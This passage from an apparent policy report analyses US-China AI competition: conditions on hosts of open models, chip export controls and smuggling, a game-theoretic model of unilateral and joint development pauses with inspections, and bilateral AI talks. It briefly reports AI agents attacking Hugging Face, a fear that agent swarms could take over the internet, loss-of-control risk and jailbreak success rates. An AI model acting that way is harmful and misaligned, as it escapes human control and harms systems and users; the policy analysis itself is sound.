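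A ban on possession would also hinder safety research, because outside researchers can study an open model in ways its developer can't block. A law could exempt them, but someone would then have to decide whether a university laboratory qualified. Defenders who need a model quickly, as Hugging Face did in July, would have the same problem.

### One condition for every host

A government could instead set safety conditions for anyone who sells access to a powerful open model, whether the model is foreign or domestic. For example, an American cloud company that wanted to offer Kimi K3 would first have to test it for abilities such as hacking, or obtain reliable test results. If those abilities exceeded a set level, the company would have to screen requests for misuse, know who its largest customers were and report serious incidents.

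A host that runs its own filter could restore much of the protection that a developer left out. TechRepublic reports a test in which a DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests after a jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. If a host's filter caught nine in ten of the requests DeepSeek answered, the rate would fall to about 9%. That catch rate is an assumption, and such filters also block some harmless requests.

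A condition that applies equally to American and foreign models also avoids the need to decide whether Composer 2 is Chinese. It has a better chance in court than a ban on model files, since Stout thinks restrictions on services and transactions are the most likely to survive. It would also give foreign developers a reason to test their models. If American hosts needed evidence about a model's hacking ability, Moonshot could win customers by publishing that evidence, even though no American safety law applies to Moonshot.

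The condition could easily become a ban in practice. If every small host had to repeat expensive tests, most would stop offering open models, and customers would return to the largest American companies. Regulators could reduce the cost by accepting one good evaluation for each version of a model and applying the heavier duties only to models with dangerous abilities. They would also need an exception for verified defenders, because a misuse filter would often block their work.

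A test would do little to prevent dependence, because a Chinese model that passed could still take the whole market. It also can't guarantee that a developer hasn't hidden something in the weights. A rule based on origin seems reasonable for government systems and power grid controls, where a hidden flaw could do great damage and there are few buyers. When Airbnb uses Qwen to handle complaints about broken boilers, the condition on hosts would address more of the risk than a ban on the model, and would cost the company less.

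## Can export controls lengthen the lead?

Conditions on hosts apply only once a foreign model exists. Export controls act earlier, by limiting the chips a follower needs to build one. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and supporters of domestic safety rules can argue that the restrictions make the delays from those rules easier to accept. If followers lack computing power, the lead grows. A company that is a year ahead can spend a month or two on tests that it might skip if it were six weeks ahead. Defenders would also have longer to prepare before an open model arrived, even if the rules didn't slow the leader.

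The argument fails if followers get enough chips anyway, or if they can catch up without them.

### The licensed sale of H200 chips

Nvidia still can't sell Chinese buyers its two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Rubin. In December 2025 President Trump said that it could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which belongs to the older Hopper generation. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse a licence and began judging each application separately, as Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains. Shipments to China can't exceed half the quantity sold to American customers. The chips must first pass through the United States, where they incur a 25% tariff and undergo independent testing.

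Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and officials approved licences for more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved buyers include Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon designates as Chinese military companies. Nvidia could send 75,000 H200s each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, but Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, notes that the documents still listed these orders as "not shipped".

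Few chips arrived because Beijing restricts imports of the H200. The H200 is better than the domestic alternatives, but Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November, pending permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

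Graylin and Rosenwasser take Beijing's attitude as a sign that China is not racing towards advanced AI at any cost, since a country doing that would buy the better chip. If they are right, American companies need a longer lead less than they claim. But Beijing may be accepting slower progress now to depend less on American suppliers later.

### Renting, smuggling and Chinese-made chips

Before November 2026, an American chip supplier needed a licence to sell to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world. But a data centre in Malaysia could buy the same chips and rent them to that company. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that rented access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later (Singh, 2026, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

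Under the Commerce Department's rule of 19 November, a supplier needs a licence for chips that it knows are going to a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. A cluster at the limit would need about a year to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach the American one of 10^26. The limit is low enough to cover any data centre that could train a flagship model.

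A data centre can't avoid the limit by splitting the work among linked sites. It also can't avoid it by changing its customers after the chips arrive, because the rule covers later changes of use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier has to treat a data centre's refusal to identify its customers as a warning sign. But officials could approve most licence applications. They will decide case by case, and Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't say which factors they will weigh.

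The rule also seems to leave out chips inside the United States, since those never leave the country. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would close that gap by treating remote access as an export. The Carnegie Endowment sets out the case for not restricting cloud services, which is that renting keeps customers with American companies, lets Washington see some of what Chinese companies are doing, and allows it to threaten to cut off access later.

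Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. The lowest figure is better supported than the higher estimates because it is close to what indictments and press investigations document. Because of smuggling, the November rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is American.

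Chinese manufacturers can't yet fill the gap. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who supports the controls, testified in June 2026 that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. He cited estimates that in 2026 Huawei would produce computing power equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, while the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million.

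### The attempt to control weights

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to control models as well as chips. Its AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers for chip exports and required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule excluded published weights because anyone can download them. For a similar reason, it exempted private models trained with less computation than the largest published one.

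The second exemption was based on the number of operations used to train a model, not on the model's ability. If a follower had published a model as good as an American one but trained with a fifth of the computation, the American company would still have needed a licence to export its own. The rule mainly protected the leaders' weights from reaching a rival through a foreign office or data centre, and did nothing about the followers' weights.

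The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed both the rule and the weight control in November 2026. The United States no longer has a general export control on model weights. The June 2026 order against Anthropic shows that the government can still restrict one company's models, but a similar order would have little effect on a company in Beijing with no American assets.

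### Why a large compute gap has meant a short lag

According to Epoch AI's October estimate, the largest known Chinese training run used about 2 × 10^25 operations, and xAI's Grok 4 used about 25 times as many. If followers relied only on the falling cost of training, they would need 35 months to close a 25-fold gap with costs falling threefold a year, or 17 months with costs falling tenfold. The lag measured in autumn 2026 was six or seven months.

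One explanation is that a single training run needs only a small part of a country's chips. The table is based on an assumed 100-day run, with chips operating at 40% of their top speed.

| Training run | Operations | H100 or H200 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Chinese run | 2 × 10^25 | 5,800 |
| Run at the American threshold | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 145,000 |

China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. A run like the largest Chinese one would occupy 0.3% of them, and a run at the American threshold of 10^26 operations would occupy 1.5%. But the chips are spread among many companies, and most are in use for other work. The 75,000 H200s that Nvidia could have sold Alibaba would have given that one company enough chips to finish a run at the threshold in about 40 days.

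Followers also get help that a count of operations leaves out, such as published research and distillation. And they may have better chips than the controls allow. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. Singh reports the claim without independent confirmation. If it is true, the short lag is better evidence that officials enforced the controls poorly than that chips matter little.

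The same cost formula gives a rough idea of what better enforcement could add. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reports forecasts that, without the new rule, renting would have supplied nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 and smuggling another 7%. Suppose that both stopped and nothing replaced them. Chinese developers would keep about 60% of their computing power, and the extra wait would be

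extra months = 12 × ln(1/0.6) / ln(r)

where r is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. That is 5.6 months if r is 3 and 2.7 months if r is 10. Complete enforcement might therefore add three to six months. The projection Tom's Hardware reported, of a lag of nine months after followers lose both chips and American outputs, implies an increase of two or three.

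These are national averages, and companies differ. Moonshot prefers to rent abroad, so it could lose far more than 40% of its supply. The formula also assumes that a company cuts everything equally, but a company would probably protect its flagship run and cut something else.

### Building a model once and running it for millions

A model is trained once, but it uses computing power every time it answers. By the usual rule of thumb, running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. Kimi K3 has about 104 billion active parameters, so each token takes about 2 × 10^11 operations. If ten million people each used 100,000 tokens a day, serving them for 100 days would take as much computation as the largest Chinese training run.

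Export controls limit how many customers a company can serve more than how capable a model it can train. Moonshot had enough chips to train K3, but three days after launching it, the company had too few to accept new subscribers. A chip shortage also slows the experiments that use most of a developer's computing power, so its effects may appear in the design of the next model, a year or more later.

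A follower's ability to build the model once matters most for a rule on leading developers. After the follower publishes its weights, an American or Singaporean host can supply the chips to run the model, so export controls on China no longer limit how many people use it. A chip shortage also gives a company a reason to publish its weights. Export controls might therefore delay a follower's model by a few months while making it more likely to be open.

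The controls do more against a follower that keeps its model private. A Chinese agency that wanted to run 100,000 hacking agents at once would need chips for all of them, and could not run a secret operation through a foreign host.

### Have the controls backfired?

Critics think the controls have helped China more than they have hurt it. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, writes that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three months while Washington was tightening the controls. He thinks they pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips and find more efficient methods. He accepts that they have limited Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC in the short term, and that they could buy time in a conflict. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* takes a similar position. The controls still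 make China spend more money and time, but they can't determine who leads in AI when developers everywhere build on open models.

A gap of two or three months is shorter than most measurements from 2026, including both government institutes' estimates for hacking. A gap can also shrink for reasons unrelated to the controls. DeepSeek copied an idea that OpenAI had just shown to work for its reasoning models, which would have needed few chips under any policy.

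The claim that export controls help Chinese chipmakers has better support. The day after the Commerce Department released the November rule, SMIC's shares rose as much as 9%, while Z.ai's fell 6.8% and MiniMax's fell as much as 6.5%. Investors evidently expected the rule to hurt Chinese AI developers and help Chinese chipmakers, so both critics and defenders of the controls can cite this reaction. But looser controls might not have slowed Chinese chip-making much. When Washington allowed sales of the H200, Beijing kept most of the chips out to protect its own chipmakers.

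Efficiency gains are a harder problem for defenders of export controls. Kyle Chan told a House committee that limited access to computing power is one reason Chinese companies concentrate on efficient models. A method that cuts the cost of a model makes it easier for everyone to run, including people with bad intentions, and chip controls can't reverse this. However, the leading developers can use published methods too, and they have more chips.

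Chip shortages may also leave less computing power for safety testing, as people at Chinese laboratories told Graylin in July. But UK AISI's simulated network attack cost less than $50 an attempt with the open models, so an evaluation with many attempts would cost little compared with a flagship training run. Shortages may matter more for research into making models safer, which requires repeated training.

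Defenders answer that the controls take years to work. Until October 2023, Nvidia sold China slightly weaker chips designed to comply with the first rules. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train V3, the model it built R1 on. R1 is therefore not evidence about the later rules that ended those sales. Smuggled and rented chips then kept followers supplied until at least late 2026. Defenders think that without any controls, followers would have been even closer to the leaders, and perhaps level with them.

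Supporters' claim that foreign developers would have advanced faster without the controls is plausible, because companies with more chips would surely have trained larger models. But nobody can observe that alternative, so supporters could use the claim to excuse any result. The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, compares the controls with the joint Western embargo on technology for the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, which slowed its targets without stopping them. It recommends judging chip controls by whether they do the same.

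### What data would decide

The most basic unknown is how much computing power China has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives an estimate that it considers reliable only to within a factor of ten. It attributes most of the uncertainty to rented access and smuggling, and says that any judgment of the controls is guesswork without a credible figure.

The November rule should produce some of this information. Data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must obtain licences by 17 February 2027 to continue, and their applications would show how much those companies rent. American suppliers that use the exemption for American customers in the five new countries must report every transaction monthly. Officials could publish totals without naming customers. The House committee has already released far more detail than that.

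National totals would still not show why a particular model came out when it did. To explain that, researchers would need to know the number and type of chips used for each Chinese flagship model, and how each company divides its computing power among training, experiments and serving customers. DeepSeek has published some of these figures, but Moonshot published none for K3.

Researchers will be able to test whether export controls lengthen the lead by measuring the lag in 2027, if they choose private benchmarks in advance and keep using the same ones. A growing lag would support defenders of the controls, and an unchanged lag after a year of strict enforcement would support critics. But Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation five weeks before the chip rule took effect, so either change could cause a longer lag. If Kyle Chan is right that distillation mainly helps with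 updates between flagship models, the timing of releases could show which change was responsible. Late flagships with punctual updates would suggest that the chip rule caused the delay, while late updates would suggest that the distillation defences did.

The policy may change before anyone can test it. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that President Trump suggested on Fox News in November that Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced.

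## Could the leading countries slow down, alone or together?

Export controls are meant to slow the follower. The leading country could also slow down, alone or with the follower, to give safety work time to keep up with new abilities. President Trump rejects a slowdown because he thinks the United States must keep its lead over China. He said in September that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026).

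How much a leader can slow down depends on how the follower makes progress, according to a model by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University.

### How long could a leader stop?

In the model, the follower's progress each month is

a + δG

where a is what its own research adds, G is the gap between it and the leader, and δ is the share of that gap it closes each month by learning from the leader, for example through published ideas or distillation. This learning slows as the gap closes, because the follower has less left to learn.

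Suppose the leader is six months ahead and the follower is keeping pace, so it makes one month's worth of progress every month. Its own research supplies 0.2 of that and the leader supplies the other 0.8, which makes δ about 13% of the gap per month. If the leader stops, the follower slows down too. Its speed is 0.6 when the gap has halved and 0.33 when it is one month behind. It draws level after

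(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) = 7.5 × ln 5 ≈ 12 months

A country with a six-month lead can therefore stop for a year before the follower catches up. A follower that relied entirely on its own research would catch up in six months.

Gan took both the 12 months and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI forecasts and scenarios, and calculated what kind of follower would fit them. In his full model, where research speeds up over time, the follower's own research is as productive as if it had 1.7% of the leader's compute. That seems low for a country with companies as rich as Alibaba, though perhaps not for a single start-up.

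The time shrinks if the follower has more compute. Gan gives a formula for a follower that is six months behind and learns nothing from the leader:

| Follower's compute, as a share of the leader's | Months needed to catch a leader that has stopped |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.4 |
| 50% | 6.0 |
| 25% | 8.0 |
| 10% | 11.3 |

A follower with equal compute needs less than six months to catch up because it has more chips now than the leader had when it made the same progress. The times rise slowly down the table because Gan assumes that research output grows only with the square root of compute. Even so, keeping the follower at a tenth of the leader's compute would let the leader stop for seven months longer than if they had equal compute. Export controls and a slowdown can therefore support each other.

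Secrecy may help more than chip controls. In the 12-month case, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months, while halving the rate at which it learns from the leader adds 2.9 months.

A leader could also slow down without stopping. In the simple example above, a leader at half speed would never lose its lead, because it would still move faster than the 0.2 that the follower's own research supplies. The lead would fall to about three months after a year and settle at just over two. But if the follower's own research supplied 0.5, the lead would shrink towards nothing. Nobody has measured which figure is closer to the truth. A smaller lead also leaves less time in an emergency. If the leader had to stop completely, say after an accident, when its lead was down to two months, the follower would catch up in about six months instead of 12.

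### Domestic rules that raise the world's risk

A rule can make the leader safer but the world more dangerous. Gan's scenario begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader gets from one point to the other in 18 months. Each month has some chance of a catastrophe, such as people losing control of an AI system. That chance rises with the models' abilities and how fast they improve, and falls as researchers learn more about safety. At full speed, the leader's own risk of a catastrophe over the whole period is 75%. Gan took this figure too from the AI Futures Project, and he describes his numbers as a scenario, not an estimate.

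He then tests two rules. A *risk ceiling* makes the leader slow down whenever its monthly risk would pass a limit. A *research lag* lets the leader use only models that are some months old for its AI research, so that its newest model can't speed up work on the next one. Without a follower, the ceiling lowers the leader's risk from 75% to 65%, and the lag lowers it to 68%. With a follower racing too, the ceiling raises the world's risk from 80% to 97%, and the lag raises it to 87%.

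This happens because three quarters of the leader's risk falls in the second half of the climb in ability, which takes only the last three months at full speed. Both rules slow the leader during that half. This gives the follower, which neither rule slows and which learns about safety half as fast, time to reach the same dangerous levels while the leader is still working. The follower's share of the world's risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47 under the ceiling and 36 under the lag.

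The result depends on the assumption that the danger from both countries ends when the first one finishes, for example because it uses its AI to stop the other's. Delay then costs the world extra months of exposure. Gan also calculates what happens if each country carries on until it finishes:

| What the leader does while the follower races | World's risk if the first to finish ends the danger | World's risk if both carry on |
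|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Obeys a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for research | 87% | 97% |
| Limits capability research to 5% of compute and spends 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Stops for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |

If both carry on, the ceiling and the lag make almost no difference. Limiting capability research from the start works better in both columns, because it spreads the delay over the whole period and moves compute into safety. At full speed, the leader spends half its compute on capability research and 5% on safety.

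This matters for stricter laws that would limit how fast companies develop AI, but it doesn't count against the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which set no such limit.

### What a joint pause would need

A pause by both countries removes the racing follower. In the scenario, a joint pause of 12 months cuts the world's risk to 27%, which is hardly better than the 29% the leader achieves by stopping alone. The advantage of an agreement is that it can last longer. A leader that stops alone for more than a year loses its lead, while two countries that stop together can continue, and the risk falls to 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36. (If each country's danger lasts until it finishes its own programme, a 24-month joint pause only brings the risk down to 79%.)

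Both governments would be tempted to cheat. Gan gives each outcome a value to a government:

- 3.2 if it advances secretly while the other waits
- 2.5 if both pause
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it waits while the other advances

Without inspections, each government does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1.0, although both would prefer 2.5.

Inspections can change this. Suppose inspectors discover a secret programme at random, at an average rate of m times a month. If they find it before the cheat has caught up with the frozen leader, the other country restarts its own programme and both end up racing. At the beginning of the pause they have 12 months. With a rate of 0.032 a month, or one discovery every 31 months on average, the chance of a discovery in time is 32%. Cheating is then worth

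0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 = 2.5

which is the same as honest cooperation. Inspectors don't need to be certain of catching a cheat to remove the incentive. They only need to make cheating no better than keeping the agreement.

Inspections also have a cost, which Gan puts at 27 times the monthly rate for each country. At the start that is 0.86, which leaves each country with 1.64 from cooperating, more than the 1.0 it would get from racing. Gan finds that, in general, a pause can hold when the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Even then, both countries may race, because each will race if it expects the other to.

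### Why time runs out

During a pause, both countries keep installing chips, partly to serve their customers. In the model, compute doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every year. A secret programme that started after two years would have four times the research capacity it would have had at the beginning, although neither country's models had improved. It would need less time to catch up, so inspectors would have to work faster, which costs more.

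| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Discoveries needed per month | Value of cooperating after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Once cooperation is worth less than 1.0, a country would rather race than pay for the inspections. In the example this happens at month 18.9, when a cheat needs just under seven months to catch up. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds through month 31.8. The calculation stops there because the planned 36-month pause is so close to its end that the leader would restart before a cheat could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't start.

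Other inputs also change when the agreement ends. If a country needs two months to restart its programme after a discovery, the agreement lasts until month 10.9. If the follower promises to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors check this too, cooperation becomes more valuable and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. A follower with equal compute and a six-month lag could catch up in 4.4 months, so at the baseline cost no agreement could begin. Because the whole effect comes from growing compute, an agreement that also froze the number of chips would not expire in this model, though both countries would have to give up other uses of the new chips.

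The value of 1.0 for racing assumes a 40% risk of catastrophe. When Gan instead uses the 80% from his own scenario, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating by racing, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of inspection can deter cheating. The threat becomes credible only after six months of safety research, and the agreement then holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Countries that think AI is extremely dangerous find a pause hardest to enforce, even though they have the most to gain from one.

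Month 18.9 is not a forecast. Gan writes that no evidence guides some of the values he gives to each outcome, and he also chose the monitoring cost of 27 himself. He counts being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, yet in the same model a leader that ignored a follower's cheating and restarted on schedule would still finish first. The model does show that the visible gap between two countries is a poor guide to how long an agreement can last, because a country that cheats can speed up every month even if the gap stays the same.

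### Plan A and Amodei's proposal

The AI Futures Project published a proposal called Plan A in July 2026. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They pause development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country declares its computing power. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, developers train models only in audited clusters, and researchers work openly.

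Plan A's pause would last five years, about three times as long as Gan's example can support. It would need cheaper inspections, a limit on chips or some other change that lengthened the time a cheat needs. Open research helps inspectors see what each side is doing, but it also helps the follower learn from the leader, and in Gan's model faster learning shortens the time a cheat needs.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, begins with his own country. He argues that companies must improve their models more slowly, which he says doesn't mean halting training, and that an extra year or two spent on making the models safe would greatly reduce the danger. He cites the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and worries that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet.

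His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order. Each company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, which Anthropic has promised to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible".

Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He wants to limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protect models better against theft and act against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further and proposed legislation with "speed limits" to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.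 It calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first, and asks the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

This kind of speed limit resembles Gan's research lag, so the same warning applies if a follower is racing and gets close. How much the United States could slow down alone also depends on its lead, which most estimates put at six or seven months. In the simple version of Gan's model, running at half speed for two years would gain one of Amodei's extra years without losing the lead, provided the follower's own research is as weak as the model assumes.

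China's commerce ministry dismissed the first essay as a Cold War script, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) quotes Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance. The suspicion is not surprising, since Amodei asks China to cooperate and Washington to deny it chips.

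Gan's game shows why it is difficult to combine chip controls with an agreement. The controls slow the follower, which gives the leader more time to react to cheating. But if they also meant that the United States would win 55% of the power at stake in a race instead of half, China would gain less from cooperating and more from cheating, and the agreement would end at month 10.8 instead of 18.9. The model doesn't combine the two effects, so it can't show which is larger.

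At Davos in January 2026, both Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were willing to slow down somewhat if Chinese companies agreed, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*. But neither can offer Chinese companies chips, which they want most.

### Could inspectors catch a cheat?

The usual objections to a joint slowdown are that nobody could verify it and that the other side would cheat. These are one objection, because cheating is tempting only if inspectors are likely to miss it.

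One reason for pessimism about countries slowing down together is that a government could hide a large training run. The largest known Chinese run would need only a few thousand chips, and outsiders know only very roughly how many China has. A government could hide a cluster of that size in many places.

However, a training run is only part of a programme. Chinese developers use much more compute on experiments than on final runs, and a secret programme to overtake the leader would need chips, electricity and staff for many months. Under an agreement like Plan A, inspectors would also enter declared data centres with the host's consent, which American officials can't do now. They would then look for undeclared sites, which is a smaller job than estimating everything from outside.

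The inspectors in Gan's model are better than real ones would be, because they never raise a false alarm and everyone believes what they find. The model's cost of inspection includes only money and effort. Gan points out that this leaves out an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country's security. An inspector who confirms that a Chinese data centre isn't training a new model may also learn how China's military uses AI.

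A president would also struggle to justify the 32% detection rate to Congress, because a government that cheated would still succeed about two times in three. Those odds make cheating no better than cooperating only on average. Cutting the cheat's chance of success to one in ten would take about 0.19 discoveries a month at the start, more than three times what either country would pay for in the example.

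Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. They could help because staff working inside a company are harder to deceive than visitors. But China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside its AI companies.

Arms control offers some encouragement, because the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles despite deep distrust. American officials planning how to verify those limits in 1989 asked both whether they could detect cheating and whether they could respond to it in time. Inspectors would have a harder job with AI in one respect, because a hidden AI project, unlike a hidden missile, can become more useful each year as computers improve.

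### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Official talks are at a much earlier stage than any of these proposals. The two governments first discussed AI formally in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the Geneva talks did not continue after the American administration changed, mainly because generalist diplomats ran them without the technical agencies.

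Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. The following week, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI governance, South China Morning Post (2026) reported. The US government at first issued no statement. In September, officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

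On 25 September the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue was to meet by November. The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" as the name for AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Express Tribune reported that China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to Reuters, as relayed in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), the two sides agreed to discuss the technology's benefits as well as its risks.

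Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side of the AI dialogue with China. On 10 November he said the two sides expected to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in charge of them. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quotes the speech in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to China's state news agency. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement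 on "minimum guardrails" but does not list them.

The incident channel still lacked details on the day of the summit, and Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that officials would settle them in the following days. It is unclear whether the dialogue promised by November has met as a separate body. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

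Neither leader seems ready to discuss a slowdown. At the Shenzhen summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI. The American rule limiting China's use of overseas data centres has the same date as his meeting with Xi. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had urged both governments to use September's talks to start discussing how to moderate the pace of AI development. It accepted that nobody should expect a treaty and that the two countries don't trust each other, but thought recent incidents made it more foolish not to try.

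Lack of trust is one obstacle. Another, Asia Society argues, is that neither government has an institution that can both judge a frontier model and act on the judgment. In the United States, CAISI tests models but can't block a release, and its agreements with companies are voluntary. Agencies with more power, such as the National Security Agency, aren't set up to judge model behaviour other than hacking. China spreads the work across several ministries and also has no clear evaluator. Asia Society therefore expects one to two years of work to produce contacts between technical experts, political oversight and a few narrow confidence-building measures, starting with hacking and the misuse of biology.

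### Do the talks cover open weights?

Hardly any of the items on the agenda would change what a follower may publish.

| Item | When | Bearing on followers and open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Chengdu, July 2026 | Concerns how followers catch up. China made no concrete commitments |
| Incident channel | Announced September | Could carry a warning about an open model, but wouldn't restrict one |
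| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Announced September | No public commitment on either |
| Exchange of testing methods | Expected, as of November | Would matter if China then required tests before developers publish weights |
| People in military decisions | Shenzhen, November | None |

The exchange of testing methods comes closest to addressing the gap in rules on leading developers. China doesn't yet require developers to test a model for abilities such as hacking before publishing its weights. An exchange would not create that requirement, but Chinese regulators would need the methods before they could impose it.

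China's diplomacy otherwise favours openness. At the World AI Conference in July, Xi urged other countries to use open-source AI, and he later proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of large developing economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He could hardly accept a broad limit on publishing model weights so soon afterwards.

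A joint pause would indirectly slow the progress of open-weight models. If Chinese developers stopped building more capable models, they would have none to publish, and the best open model would stay about as capable as it was. People could still improve the models already published, and developers in countries outside the pause could keep building more capable ones.

A narrower promise might be easier to keep, such as one by both governments that their developers will not publish the weights of any model that passes a set level of skill at designing pathogens. Inspectors may miss a secret training run, but anyone can download published weights and test them. Publishing also gives no secret advantage, so a government has less reason to cheat. Asia Society thinks nuclear, biological and similar weapons may be the most workable early subject for technical talks, since neither government wants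 dangerous abilities to spread to others.

Such a promise would also have weaknesses. By the time anyone tested the weights and found a breach, the model would be on computers around the world. China could enforce the rule by refusing export licences, which its October draft would make automatic, but the United States has no comparable power over published weights, and a US limit could be challenged on free speech grounds. Developers in other countries would still be free to publish. The public accounts of the talks don't mention such a rule.
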